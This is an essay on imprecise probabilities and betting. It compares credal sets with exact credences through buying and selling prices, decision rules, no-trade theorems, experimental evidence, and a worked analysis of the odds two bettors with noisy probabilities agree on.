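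The two explanations predict different choices if you may name blue or yellow yourself after somebody has filled the urn. The seller then cannot stack it against your colour, so suspicion gives you no reason to prefer red, whereas a cautious person with a range for each colour would still prefer it. However, she could also toss a fair coin to decide between blue and yellow. Her probability of winning would then be half of b plus half of y, which is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. This probability is the same under every member of her credal set, so even caution gives her no reason to prefer red to the coin toss.

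Many people make the choices, but that doesn't show the choices are rational. If Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right, people in an honest experiment are following a useful habit where it doesn't apply. People who find the choices reasonable on reflection, even when they don't suspect a trick, have the better case for credal sets.

### Ties and incomparable tickets

The standard theory also assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two tickets, a rational person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Kaplan denies this, holding that a rational person can instead be undecided. Being indifferent requires having concluded that the two tickets are equally good, which an undecided person has not done.

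A small sweetener distinguishes a tie between two bets from incomparability. Suppose someone can have either a ticket that pays $1 if toothpaste comes out of the bag next or one that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. If her credence in toothpaste is exactly 0.50, the tickets tie, and adding one cent to the coin ticket makes it worth 51 cents to her, so she should take it. If her credence in toothpaste runs from 0.10 to 0.80, the toothpaste ticket is worth 10 cents at one end of that range and 80 cents at the other. The coin ticket is better at the low end and worse at the high end, with or without the extra cent, so the tickets remain incomparable.

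The sweetener matters because it makes indecision differ from indifference in how she behaves. Without it, a strict behaviourist would say that she prefers whichever ticket she takes, or at least likes it no less than the other, and that her indecision is therefore just indifference.

In an experiment, though, noise could produce much the same choices. Suppose a person's exact number for toothpaste averages 0.50 but varies from one judgement to the next with a standard deviation of 0.17, near the low end of what Sundh and colleagues found. She has a definite preference on each occasion, and an extra cent rarely reverses it. She takes the coin ticket half the time without the cent and about 52% of the time with it, a difference an experimenter would need thousands of choices to detect.

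Incomplete preferences lead directly to credal sets. The theorems that derive exact probabilities from a person's preferences require those preferences to be complete. If they are not, each consistent way of completing them yields a probability function, and together these functions make up a credal set. This was essentially Kaplan's approach. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, start instead from comparisons of confidence. They hold that nothing in a person's mind is intrinsically "0.69-ish", since the number only represents how her confidence in one claim compares with her confidence in others. If some of those comparisons are missing, more than one set of numbers will fit.

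Defenders of exact credences can reply that a rational person should fill the gaps in their preferences, since many patterns of choice that conflict with exact credences look irrational. Carr adds that if credences are whatever best explains a person's behaviour, and rational people behave as if they had exact ones, a credal set is a pointless complication. Both replies depend on an account of rational choice that Kaplan would not accept. But even if Kaplan is right that rationality permits incomplete preferences, that does not show that it requires them. To show that completeness is sometimes a fault, he relies on the claim that exact credences fail to properly reflect the evidence.

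### Declining both sides of a bet

A person who suspends judgement about the stranger's bag might want to refuse every bet on it. An exact credence doesn't allow for that, because her expected gain from buying a ticket equals her expected loss from selling it at the same price. At any price, she should therefore find at least one side acceptable. If her credence in toothpaste is 0.54, she expects to gain 6 cents by selling a ticket for 60 cents, however little evidence she has. A credal set allows her to find both sides unacceptable.

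Similarly, the philosopher Franz Huber treated the lower probability of a claim as the degree to which the evidence supports it. The degree to which the evidence supports neither the claim nor its negation is then 1 minus the sum of their lower probabilities. For a range of 0.10 to 0.80, the lower probabilities are 0.10 and 0.20, so this degree is 0.70. With exact credences, the two probabilities always sum to 1, so it is zero.

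One reply is that a person with exact credences suspends judgement by having a credence of 0.50, or more generally that she should spread her credence as evenly as the evidence allows. This works for a coin, but for the bag the result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she divides them into "toothpaste" and "something else", toothpaste gets 1/2. If she adds "jellyfish" as a third possibility, toothpaste gets 1/3. Jon Williamson, who defends the even spread, accepts that the result depends on the language used to describe the case, but argues that the choice of language reflects some of our evidence.

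Jake Chandler showed in 2014 that the problem is more serious when the unknown is a quantity. Suppose you know only that a train takes between one and two minutes to travel a kilometre. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible times, the probability that it takes less than a minute and a half is 1/2. But you also know that the train's speed is between 0.5 and 1 kilometre per minute, and that it takes less than a minute and a half if its speed is above 2/3. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible speeds instead, the probability is 2/3. No exact credence is even over both time and speed, although they describe the same journey. The set of all probability functions is the same whichever description you use.

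Carr replies more simply that someone whose credence in a claim is not close to 0 or 1 is already withholding judgement about it, and that defenders of imprecise credences want her to do so a second time. This seems right about belief but does not quite answer the point about bets. People with exact credences may decline both sides because they fear losing money more than they value gaining it, or because they suspect that the stranger knows what is in the bag. The betting argument therefore depends on someone who has no such worries and still refuses at every price between 0.10 and 0.80. It will not persuade anyone who thinks she is merely being timid.

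### Permitted or required?

Some of these arguments would show only that a rational person may have an imprecise credence, others that she sometimes must. Mahtani illustrates the difference with a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. On Joyce's view, if that is all you know, your credence has to cover the whole range. On the permissive view, your credence must stay within the range but need not cover all of it, so an exact 0.35 would be fine.

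Extra information can change what Joyce requires. Suppose someone drew the coin at random from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads had a partner equally biased towards tails. This coin's chance of heads could still be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, but Joyce now allows a credence of exactly 0.50. His position is therefore less strict than the chance grounding thesis, which requires credences to cover every chance the evidence leaves open. Roger White formulated that thesis but did not endorse it.

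Richard Jeffrey was willing to spread his credence evenly over the possibilities and treat that spread as an exact description of his own uncertainty, where Kaplan would see unjustified precision. Carr argues only that exact credences are always permissible, which is compatible with Jeffrey's view. Elga goes further, holding that perfect rationality requires them.

Elga's claim allows two people with the same evidence to rationally hold different credences, as long as each credence is exact. Bob could put a home win at 0.30, for example, and his friend could put it at 0.50. Disagreement between reasonable people is therefore no argument for one person having an imprecise credence.

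Carr's replies seem to me to defeat the claim that unspecific evidence requires an imprecise credence, but they do little against the claim that it permits one. The permissive view has a problem, though, if a person may switch freely between exact and imprecise credences. Builes and colleagues imagine Delia, whose evidence supports a credence of 0.1 in intelligent life on other planets but who would enjoy believing in it. Under some ways of scoring accuracy, she has no reason not to widen her credence to the whole range from 0 to 1, and then no reason not to narrow it to 0.9. She would end up with the belief she wanted without having learned anything. Builes and colleagues conclude that, without new evidence, it can be rational to move from an imprecise credence to an exact one, such as from a range for the toothpaste to 0.54, but it is always irrational to move the other way.

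## Which bets will buyers and sellers with imprecise credences accept?

In 1961, Cedric Smith proposed that someone whose credence is a range needs two prices. Peter Walley later built a general theory of statistical inference on this idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*.

### A buying price and a selling price

In Walley's theory, which de Cooman and Zaffalon summarise in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, a person's lower probability for a claim is the highest price at which she will surely buy a ticket on it. Her upper probability is the lowest price at which she will surely sell one. Suppose a spectator's credal set gives the home team every probability from 0.30 to 0.60. Below 0.30 she will buy, because she expects a gain by every probability in the set. Above 0.60 she will sell, for the same reason. In terms of odds, she backs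 the home team at 3.33 or longer and acts as bookmaker at 1.67 or shorter. (At exactly 0.30 or 0.60 she might only break even, and authors differ on whether to count those prices in.)

| Ticket price | Decimal odds | Her expected gain if she buys | Her expected gain if she sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.10 to 0.40 | −0.40 to −0.10 |
| 0.30 | 3.33 | 0 to 0.30 | −0.30 to 0 |
| 0.40 | 2.50 | −0.10 to 0.20 | −0.20 to 0.10 |
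| 0.50 | 2.00 | −0.20 to 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 1.67 | −0.30 to 0 | 0 to 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 1.43 | −0.40 to −0.10 | 0.10 to 0.40 |

At a price between the two, buying and selling each have an expected gain under some of her probabilities and an expected loss under others. De Cooman and Zaffalon hold that she then has no real preference between buying and selling, so if she had to choose, her choice would be arbitrary. They add that the same two prices can also describe someone who believes there is an ideal exact probability but lacks the time or resources to identify it.

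If a bettor's lowest selling price for a ticket on a home win is 0.60, her lower probability that the home team will not win is 0.40. Kerkvliet and Meester (2018), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, take the buying price alone as the degree of belief, much as Huber used the lower probability. They imagine a man who claims to be a child's father when there is no evidence either way. A bettor who starts from fifty-fifty should pay up to 50 cents for a ticket on his claim and the same for a ticket against it. Kerkvliet and Meester would let a bettor pay nothing for either ticket.

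Buying prices for bundles also differ from those that exact credences would give. In Ellsberg's urn, a cautious person pays nothing for a ticket on blue and nothing for a ticket on yellow, but up to 67 cents for the two together, because the tickets hedge each other. This violates the package principle, which the usual reading of the Dutch book argument relies on. Walley's theory replaces this principle with a weaker condition, that a person's buying price for a package must be at least the sum of her separate buying prices. The theory also requires her to pay at least the smallest amount that a bet can return, and to scale her price in proportion to the prize. Kerkvliet and Meester call the consequences of scaling debatable, since a person who would risk 1 euro on a claim must then be willing to risk a million.

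A person whose buying prices meet these three conditions will never accept a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. Her buying price for each bet is also its lowest expected value across some fixed set of probabilities. A theory of two prices is therefore nearly equivalent to a theory of credal sets, except that different sets can produce the same prices. For example, a committee of two members, with credences of 0.30 and 0.60, would buy and sell at the same prices as the spectator, whose set also contains every value in between.

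### Is a bet inside the gap forbidden or optional?

The two prices determine what the spectator will surely do outside the range between them, but leave open what she may do within it. Suppose someone quotes her 0.40, which is in that range, and she can buy, sell or decline. Which of these would be rational depends on the decision rule she uses, and the main rules give different results.

Walley favoured maximality, which permits an option unless another available option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Buying at 0.40 is worse than declining if the probability is 0.30 and better if it is 0.60, and the reverse is true of selling. For a bettor whose set includes both probabilities, no option is better than another under every probability, so she may buy, sell or decline.

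Under E-admissibility, Levi's rule, an option is permissible if it is the best available by at least one probability in the set. Buying is best for probabilities above 0.40 and selling for those below it. Declining is permissible only because her set contains 0.40, at which all three options have an expected value of zero. Neither member of the two-member committee has a probability of 0.40. One would buy and the other would sell, so Levi's rule requires the committee to bet without determining which side it takes, while maximality still allows it to decline.

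Economists more often use the worst-case rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed in 1989. Under this rule, she must choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. At a price of 0.40, the lowest expected values are −0.10 for buying, −0.20 for selling and 0 for declining, so she must decline. The same is true at every price inside the gap. A simpler rule replaces the range with its midpoint, here 0.45. This removes the gap, and she must buy at 0.40, for an expected gain of 0.05.

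| Rule | What she compares | At a price of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Each pair of options, by every probability | She may buy, sell or decline |
| E-admissibility | All the options, one probability at a time | She may buy, sell or decline |
| Worst-case expected value | The lowest expected value of each option | She must decline |
| Midpoint | Expected values at 0.45 | She must buy |

With three outcomes, imprecise credences can't always be replaced by their midpoints, because the midpoints may not add up to 1 and so may not be probabilities. Suppose a credal set contains the opinions (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) and (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) about a home win, a draw and an away win, and every mixture of them. The midpoints are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.35, which add up to 1.15.

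With more options, the other rules also give different results. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares them on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Three of the options are a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, a bet that pays 2 on tails and 3 on heads, and a sure 2.35. The first bet has the highest expected value if the probability of heads is below 0.40, and the second does if it is above 0.40. At 0.40 both are worth 2.40. The sure amount is therefore never best, so E-admissibility (Levi's rule) excludes it. It is still maximal, because neither bet beats it over the whole range. The worst-case rule selects it, because the bets are worth only 1.20 and 2.28 at worst.

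Troffaes does not say which rule is best. One argument for maximality and E-admissibility is that they leave fewer options open as the credal set shrinks, so better evidence leads to more definite advice. The worst-case rule usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance. That suits someone who wants to guard against the worst expected result, but it can make her look more decided than her evidence warrants.

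### Sticking with what one has

Under maximality, a bet inside the gap is optional, so the rule doesn't predict whether people will make one. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* makes a prediction by adding an assumption about behaviour, called inertia, to the standard axioms of rational choice, without the requirement that a person can rank every pair of options. Under inertia, a person accepts an alternative to the status quo only if she prefers it, which requires it to be better by every probability in her set. For the spectator the status quo is not betting, so she declines at every price between 0.30 and 0.60.

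Inertia and the worst-case rule agree for a bettor who starts with only cash, but they differ when she already owns a ticket. Suppose a friend gives the spectator a ticket on the home team and someone offers her 40 cents for it. Under the worst-case rule, the ticket is worth only its lowest expected value to her, 30 cents, so she should accept the offer, or any other price above 30 cents. Under inertia, she will sell only for more than 60 cents, because at lower prices some of her probabilities favour keeping the ticket. A bookmaker who issues a new ticket wants at least 60 cents under either rule, because his worst case is a high probability of having to pay out.

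A customer may pay more for insurance under the worst-case rule than under inertia. Suppose the probability that she will lose 1 dollar lies between 0.30 and 0.60. Without insurance, her worst-case expected loss is 60 cents, so under the worst-case rule she will pay a premium of up to 60 cents. Under inertia, with no insurance as the status quo, she will pay no more than 30 cents. Under the worst-case rule, therefore, "buy at the lower probability, sell at the upper" applies to people who start with no exposure to the outcome.

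### When two people can agree on a bet

Suppose a seller's probabilities for a home win run from 0.20 to 0.35 and a buyer's run from 0.45 to 0.70. The seller is sure that a bet is favourable only at prices above 0.35, and the buyer only at prices below 0.45. Any price between 0.35 and 0.45 therefore suits both, which means odds between 2.22 and 2.86. At 0.40, the seller expects to gain between 5 and 20 cents a ticket and the buyer between 5 and 30 cents. One of them will still lose the bet. Each is sure only that it is favourable under every probability in his or her own set.

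In general, a price both sides will accept exists only if the seller's upper probability is below the buyer's lower probability. If the two ranges share some probability p, the buyer will pay only less than p and the seller will accept only more than p, so no price satisfies both. As both ranges widen by equal amounts at each end, the range of prices acceptable to both shrinks until none is left.

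| Added at each end | Seller's range | Buyer's range | Prices that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| 0.03 | 0.17 to 0.38 | 0.42 to 0.73 | 0.38 to 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.40 only, where each might just break even |
| 0.08 | 0.12 to 0.43 | 0.37 to 0.78 | None |

The midpoints stay at 0.275 and 0.575 however wide the ranges become, so two people who bet on their midpoints would keep trading, as would two people with those exact credences. Under maximality without inertia, even two people with the same range of 0.30 to 0.60 may bet with each other at 0.45, because each may take either side. Overlapping ranges prevent bets only if people refuse bets they are not sure about, so the absence of trade depends on inertia or caution as much as on imprecision.

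Under the standard theory, people readily bet when their probabilities differ. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe Ann, who gives a probability of 2/3 to the price of oil being above 100 dollars a barrel in a year, and Bill, who gives it 1/3. If each puts up a dollar, each expects to gain 33 cents. But no single probability could make both want the bet, so at least one of them must be mistaken. When Alice swaps a banana for Bob's apple because their tastes differ, neither need be mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues therefore doubt that the bet makes Ann and Bill better off in the way that the swap benefits Alice and Bob. They exempt trades that share an existing risk. A scientist who gives her start-up a 0.9 chance of success may sell half the profits to an investor who puts the chance at 0.3, and both could want the deal even if they agreed on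 the probability.

### Results about prices and shared probabilities

This reasoning extends beyond a single ticket. Dow and Werlang (1988), in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, consider an investor who can buy any amount of a risky asset or sell it short (sell units she doesn't own). They show that she does neither over a range of prices, and that this range widens as she becomes more averse to uncertainty. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, restate the theorem with its assumptions: the investor's initial wealth is certain, she does not seek risk, and she judges each position by its lowest expected value over a set of probabilities. She buys below the asset's lowest expected value and sells short above its highest. In one example, an asset pays 1 in a bad state and 3 in a good one, and the probability of the good state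 is between 0.40 and 0.70. The expected payoff is then between 1.80 and 2.40, and she holds none of the asset at prices in that range.

An investor with an exact probability would neither buy nor sell at only one price, the expected value. The gap between 0.38 and 0.62 for the cautious person with 1 unit of money came from the size of the bet relative to her wealth, and it shrinks towards zero as the stake does. A gap that comes from a credal set is proportionally as wide for a one-cent ticket as for a one-dollar ticket, so offering smaller bets can distinguish the two causes.

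In *Sharing Beliefs*, Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999) study when a group of any size has no reason to bet among themselves. In their model, the group's total wealth is the same whatever happens, so there is no common risk to share. Everyone strictly dislikes risk and follows the worst-case rule, and every probability function in their sets gives each outcome some chance. Billot and colleagues prove that the group has nothing to gain from betting if and only if at least one probability function belongs to every member's set. One shared function is enough because, in any arrangement where somebody's wealth depends on the outcome, each person's uncertain wealth can be replaced with its average under the shared probabilities. The total is unchanged, nobody's worst case gets worse, and anyone who was bearing a risk is better off. If there is no shared function, a theorem about separating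 convex sets implies that there is a small bet that every participant wants.

To rule out bets from which every member of a group expects to gain, all the members must share a single probability function. It is not enough for each pair to share one. Suppose one friend puts a home win at exactly 0.25 but is unsure how to divide the rest, giving a draw and an away win between 0.25 and 0.50 each. A second friend has the same kind of view about the draw, and a third about the away win. Any two of them share a probability function. For example, the first two both allow (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). But no function fits all three views, because three probabilities of 0.25 do not add up to 1. If each friend promises to pay 33 cents to each of the others when his own outcome occurs, each expects to gain about 8 cents under every probability function he allows, although no two of them would have agreed to a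 bet between themselves.

Billot and colleagues note that a similar result holds for Bewley's theory, because a person whose current wealth is certain accepts the same bets under inertia as under the worst-case rule. They also use the theorem to argue for credal sets over exact credences. If everyone had exact credences, almost any disagreement would be a reason to bet, yet people disagree about many things and seldom bet on them. The same observation partly motivated Bewley. People with credal sets can be in what Billot and colleagues call a "grey area", where their beliefs differ, but not enough for them to bet.

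### Exact bettors who suspect each other

The scarcity of bets supports credal sets only if nothing else explains it equally well. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, Morris (1997) offers an explanation in which everyone has exact credences, but people decline bets because the person on the other side may know something they don't.

In Morris's model, two people start with different probabilities for a claim, and each then receives a private signal about it. An outsider names a price, so the price reveals nothing about either signal. The two people decide at the same time whether to accept, and the bet goes ahead only if both do. Each knows the other's starting probability and how the signals work, but not the other's signal.

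In the worked example, a signal is a number s between 0 and 1, and high numbers are more likely if the claim is true. (The density is 2s if it is true and 2(1 − s) if it is false.) The calculation is easiest with the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false, which is 3 for a probability of 0.75. A buyer's own signal multiplies her ratio by s/(1 − s). The seller's willingness to bet is bad news for her, since he accepts only if his own signal is at or below some cut-off t, and that multiplies her ratio by a further t/(2 − t):

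buyer's ratio, if the seller accepts = starting ratio × s/(1 − s) × t/(2 − t)

Suppose the buyer starts at 0.75, the seller starts at 0.25 and the price is 0.50. In equilibrium, where each responds as well as possible to the other, the buyer accepts if her signal is at least 0.50 and the seller accepts if his is at most 0.50. A buyer whose signal is exactly 0.50 learns nothing from it, so her credence stays at 0.75. But if the seller accepts, her ratio falls from 3 to 3 × 1/3 = 1, and her credence falls to 0.50. She will therefore pay no more than 50 cents for a ticket that she would otherwise value at 75 cents. She also won't sell one to this opponent for less than a dollar. An observer who inferred a credal set from her prices would conclude that her probabilities ranged from 0.50 to 1, even though she has an exact credence.

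Private information can also prevent a bet. With these signals, the two people bet only if the buyer's starting ratio is more than four times the seller's. If Bob starts at 0.30 and his friend at 0.50, their ratios are 0.43 and 1, which differ by a factor of only 2.3. So they would not make the 40-cent bet that suited them both when neither suspected the other of knowing more.

Morris proves more generally that each person has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, with their own credence in between, as long as the signals vary smoothly. With only a few possible signals, this can fail. Suppose the buyer starts with a credence of 5/6 and the seller with 1/2, and each sees a good or bad signal that is right two times in three. A buyer who has seen a bad signal accepts prices between 2/3 and 5/7, refuses prices between 5/9 and 2/3, and accepts again below 5/9. The refusals start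 at 2/3 because a seller with a good signal won't accept less than that. Below 2/3, acceptance therefore means the seller saw a bad signal, and a slightly lower price doesn't make up for this news. A credal set with a fixed range cannot produce this gap, because anyone who will surely buy at 0.70 will also surely buy at 0.60.

Bewley had already rejected the appeal to mutual suspicion because people "usually seem very fond of their own decisions" and so should not defer so readily to a stranger's. That objection is weak for professional bettors, who have learned to fear better-informed opponents. Morris's account has more difficulty with choices in which no opponent can exploit private information, such as Ellsberg's, where a person picks freely from a fixed menu. Morris concedes that a person with exact credences should ignore what others know in such cases and, like Al-Najjar and Weinstein,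 explains the behavior as a useful habit misapplied. This makes the account difficult to refute, but Morris also proposes a test. A person's aversion to unknown probabilities is genuine if hidden information could explain each of her choices separately, but only by assuming that her opponents had different information each time.

### Prices that people name

Smithson and Campbell (2009), in *Buying and Selling Prices under Risk, Ambiguity and Conflict*, measured the gap between the two prices directly. They asked 88 people about a card game in which a player draws one card from a deck of 100 and wins 10 dollars if it is a winning card. The money was hypothetical. Some participants, chosen at random, named the most they would pay to play, while the others named the lowest price at which they would sell a free ticket. Each of them priced 11 decks:

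- Five had a known share of winning cards, from 25% to 75%.
- Three had a share known only to lie in a range: 30% to 70%, 15% to 85%, or 0% to 100%.
- Three came with conflicting reports from two earlier players, such as 30% and 70%, one of which was roughly correct.

The average price was 4.32 dollars for the known decks, 3.17 for the ranges and 3.57 for the conflicting reports, although the average or middle share was 50% in each group. Sellers asked more than buyers offered even for the known decks. For a deck with a share of 50%, the fitted model implies a gap of about 39 cents. It was about 78 cents for the ranges and 65 for the conflicting reports. (The published coefficients have the opposite sign, which would make the sellers' prices the lower ones. The text describes the reverse, and the size of the gap is the same either way.)

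Half of the 78 cents therefore has nothing to do with unknown probabilities. Psychologists call the gap for known decks the endowment effect, meaning that people want more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Haggling may also contribute. Morris cites Edward Leamer's 1986 point that anyone who names her own price has a reason to quote low as a buyer and high as a seller, even if she would gladly bet either way at some odds in between.

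The other half fits the idea of a credal set in direction but not in size. If participants had taken the stated ranges as their credal sets and followed Bewley's inertia, buyers would have offered 3 dollars for the deck with 30% to 70% winning cards, and owners would have asked 7. That gap of 4 dollars would have grown to 7 for the next deck and 10 for the deck about which they knew nothing. Owners would also have asked more for these decks than for a known 50% deck, but in the fitted model they asked less. The worst-case rule correctly predicts lower prices from both groups, but it predicts no gap between buyers and owners who got their ticket free. It also predicts prices of 3 dollars, 1.50 and nothing for the three decks, which average less than half of what people named.

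Insurance fits the worst-case rule better. Smithson and Campbell cite earlier studies in which insurers demanded higher premiums when probabilities were unknown and customers were willing to pay more. Customers who assume the worst would pay more, whereas those who keep the status quo unless they are sure to gain would offer less.

Noise alone would not explain why the gap widened, since random errors that were equally likely to raise or lower a price would tend to average out within each group. But each participant named only buying prices or only selling prices, so the gap was between two groups of people. The experiment does not establish that any one person would have refused both sides of a bet at the same price.

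## What odds are fair when both bettors' probabilities are noisy?

A person with a noisy probability has one exact number each time she is asked, so unlike a cautious person with a range of probabilities, she will not refuse both sides of a bet. But if two people with noisy probabilities bet with each other repeatedly, the odds they agree on can favour the buyer or the seller, even though both their probabilities are right on average.

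Odds are fair in the usual sense if the bettor gets back her stake on average. Whelan (2026), in *Basics of Betting Markets*, shows that fair decimal odds are 1 divided by the probability of winning, so a team that wins one time in three has fair odds of 3. Two spectators cannot apply this rule directly, because they have only their own estimates of the probability. Nash asks which odds would let both of them break even over many bets when those estimates are noisy, and concludes that averaging them is not enough.

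### The game with Bob

In Nash's story, Bob's friend writes down his probability of a home win and seals it in a box. Bob states his own probability and then opens the box. The price is the average of the two numbers, and whoever has the higher number buys, staking 1 dollar. Once they know the odds and their roles, either may withdraw.

Bob's probability is 0.30 and the one in the box is 0.50, so the price is again their average, 0.40, and Bob becomes the bookmaker at odds of 2.5. Unlike Morris's bettors, neither man has reason to fear that the other knows more, because both have read the latest news about the teams. Bob considers the average fair and sees no point in having the right to withdraw.

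The averaging rule follows from requiring that both sides expect the same gain. At a price of q, a buyer with probability p expects to gain p − q on each ticket, and a seller with probability s expects to gain q − s. These gains are equal when q = (p + s)/2. The blog post *Even Odds* reaches the same rule independently. In its example, one person is 99% sure of a claim and another gives it 67%, so they bet at 83%. The post notes that plain averaging rewards dishonesty. If the doubter guesses that his opponent's number is high, he can name a number just below it, which raises the price at which he sells. Nash assumes that both bettors are honest. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) makes the same assumption and calls a bet at the midpoint "a gentleman's bet".

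The average of the two bettors' probabilities also tends to be more accurate than either one alone, as it was for one person's two guesses. This effect is called the wisdom of crowds.

### How much the two numbers vary

Nash defines the true frequency of a home win as the proportion of home wins if the match could be repeated endlessly from the same starting conditions. Call it T. Each bettor's probability is a random draw from a range centred on T, with every value in the range equally likely. The two draws are independent, and the range extends the same distance on either side:

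half-width of the range = ε × (the smaller of T and 1 − T)

The number ε sets the amount of noise, from 0 for none to 1 for the most that the formula allows.

| True frequency | Range of each bettor's number if ε = 0.5 | Range if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 to 0.075 | 0 to 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.60 to 1 |

The range has to narrow towards 0 and 1, because otherwise some draws would fall below 0 or above 1, and cutting them off would bias the rest. Nash chose the flat distribution for simplicity, rather than deriving it from a model of the brain, and worked backwards from the probabilities to the errors in the weight of evidence that would produce them. For example, when T is 0.50 and ε is 0.5, the bettor's total weight of evidence must lie between −0.48 and +0.48 bans, even though the full evidence is exactly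 balanced.

Values of ε around 0.5 or higher are plausible. The spread that Sundh and colleagues found in answers averaging 0.50 corresponds to an ε of about 0.6 to 0.9, though they found more noise in answers near 0.90 than even an ε of 1 allows. Later work on betting exchanges, such as Whelan's *Agreeing to Disagree* (2026), also assumes that bettors disagree but are right on average.

The average of two such draws varies less than either draw does. Its distribution is a triangle with its peak at T, for the same reason that two dice add up to 7 more often than to 2 or 12. So for any given true frequency, the agreed price is right on average.

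### Why the seller loses although the price is right on average

The bettors' own expected gains depend on their beliefs, but what they actually gain over many bets depends on T. For each dollar staked, the seller keeps the dollar and pays out 1/q dollars with frequency T:

seller's average gain per dollar staked = 1 − T/q

Suppose T is 0.50 and the agreed price is 0.40 in one match and 0.60 in the next. If the buyer stakes $1 each time, the seller's average gain is 1 − 0.50/0.40 in the first match, a loss of 25 cents, and 1 − 0.50/0.60 in the second, a gain of about 17 cents. He therefore loses about 4 cents a match on average, even though the errors in the price cancel.

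The difference arises because the seller sells more tickets when they are underpriced than when they are overpriced. At 0.40, the buyer's dollar buys 2.5 tickets, and the seller loses 10 cents on each. At 0.60, it buys only 1.67, and the seller gains 10 cents on each.

The same asymmetry applies to any pair of opposite errors. If the price is too high by x in one match and too low by x in another, the seller's two average gains add up to

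x/(T + x) − x/(T − x) = −2x²/(T² − x²)

which is negative whenever x is greater than zero and less than T. (Nash subtracts one gain from the other instead of adding them. That difference is positive, contrary to what the paper states, but the conclusion is correct.) In mathematical terms, 1/q is a convex function, meaning that its curve bends upwards, so the average of 1/q is greater than 1 divided by the average of q.

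At full noise, with T at 0.50, the agreed price can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The height of the triangle is 4q for prices below 0.50 and 4(1 − q) for prices above it. Multiplying by 1/q and adding up the two halves gives:

- prices from 0 to 0.50: the integral of 4 is 2
- prices from 0.50 to 1: the integral of 4/q − 4 is 4 ln 2 − 2
- average of 1/q: 4 ln 2, or about 2.77

The average odds are 2.77, although both sides would break even at odds of 2. The seller's average gain is therefore 1 − 0.50 × 2.77, a loss of about 39 cents per dollar staked, which agrees with the −0.39 that Nash reports.

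For less noise, the average of T/q has a simple form when T is 0.50 or less:

average of T/q = [(1 + ε) ln(1 + ε) + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)] / ε²

T does not appear on the right because the noise is proportional to T, so the ratio of price to true frequency has the same distribution for all these matches. Above 0.50, both the noise and the loss shrink as T rises.

| Noise (ε) | Seller's average loss per dollar if T is 0.50 or less | Seller's average loss per dollar if T is 0.80 |
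|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 0.50 | 4.6 cents | 0.3 cents |
| 0.75 | 12.5 cents | 0.6 cents |
| 1 | 38.6 cents | 1.1 cents |

Whoever sells has this disadvantage. If Bob and his friend are equally noisy, each has the higher number about half the time, so their gains as buyers offset their losses as sellers as long as neither withdraws. But in Nash's story, Bob's friend has been making money for some time by playing whenever he is the buyer and withdrawing whenever he is the bookmaker.

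The loss also depends on fixing the buyer's stake at a dollar. If the two men always traded one ticket, the seller's average gain would be q − T, which averages zero for any given true frequency. Aldous and Bruss let the number of tickets grow with the gap between a bettor's probability and the price. They find that a bettor's average gain is then proportional to the opponent's variance minus the bettor's own, so the less noisy bettor gains and equally noisy bettors break even.

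### Choosing which bets to accept

These averages hold T fixed while the price varies, but Bob and his friend see the price and do not know T. To decide whether to withdraw at odds of 5, a bettor needs to know how sellers do on average across all matches where the agreed price is 0.20.

Nash calculates this by assuming that every true frequency between 0 and 1 is equally common. For each T, the triangle gives the chance that the two numbers average 0.20, and Nash uses these chances as weights to average the possible values of T. If ε is 0.5, a price of 0.20 can come from any T between 0.133 and 0.40. This range extends much further above 0.20 than below because noise is greater for frequencies nearer the middle. A match with a true frequency of 0.35 quite often produces a price 0.10 too low, but one with a true frequency of 0.10 never produces a price 0.10 too high. Among matches priced at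 0.20, the true frequency is above 0.20 in about 59% of cases and averages about 0.220.

The seller's average gain at odds of 5, a price of 0.20, is therefore 1 − 0.220/0.20, a loss of 10 cents per dollar bet. At a price of 0.80, the true frequency averages about 0.780, so the seller gains 2.5 cents per dollar. The price is wrong by 2 cents a ticket in both cases, but a dollar buys five tickets at 0.20 and only 1.25 at 0.80. At a price of 0.50, the possible errors are symmetrical and both sides break even.

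The agreed prices are therefore unbiased but not calibrated, like the judgements in the example based on Erev and colleagues' work. Aldous and Bruss describe the two properties as different regression lines through the same scatter plot of estimated and true probabilities. The lines nearly coincide if the errors are small.

So a player who can withdraw should buy only at odds above 2 and sell only at odds below 2:

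| Role | Odds above 2 | Odds below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Bet | Withdraw |
| Seller | Withdraw | Bet |

Bob discovers this rule by asking his other friends about their past games. The friend was right to withdraw as a seller at long odds, but he would have made more money if, at short odds, he had withdrawn as a buyer and stayed in as a seller. If ε is 0.5 and the opponent never withdraws, always buying and never selling earns about 1.4 cents a match on a $1 stake, while Bob's rule earns about 2.4 cents.

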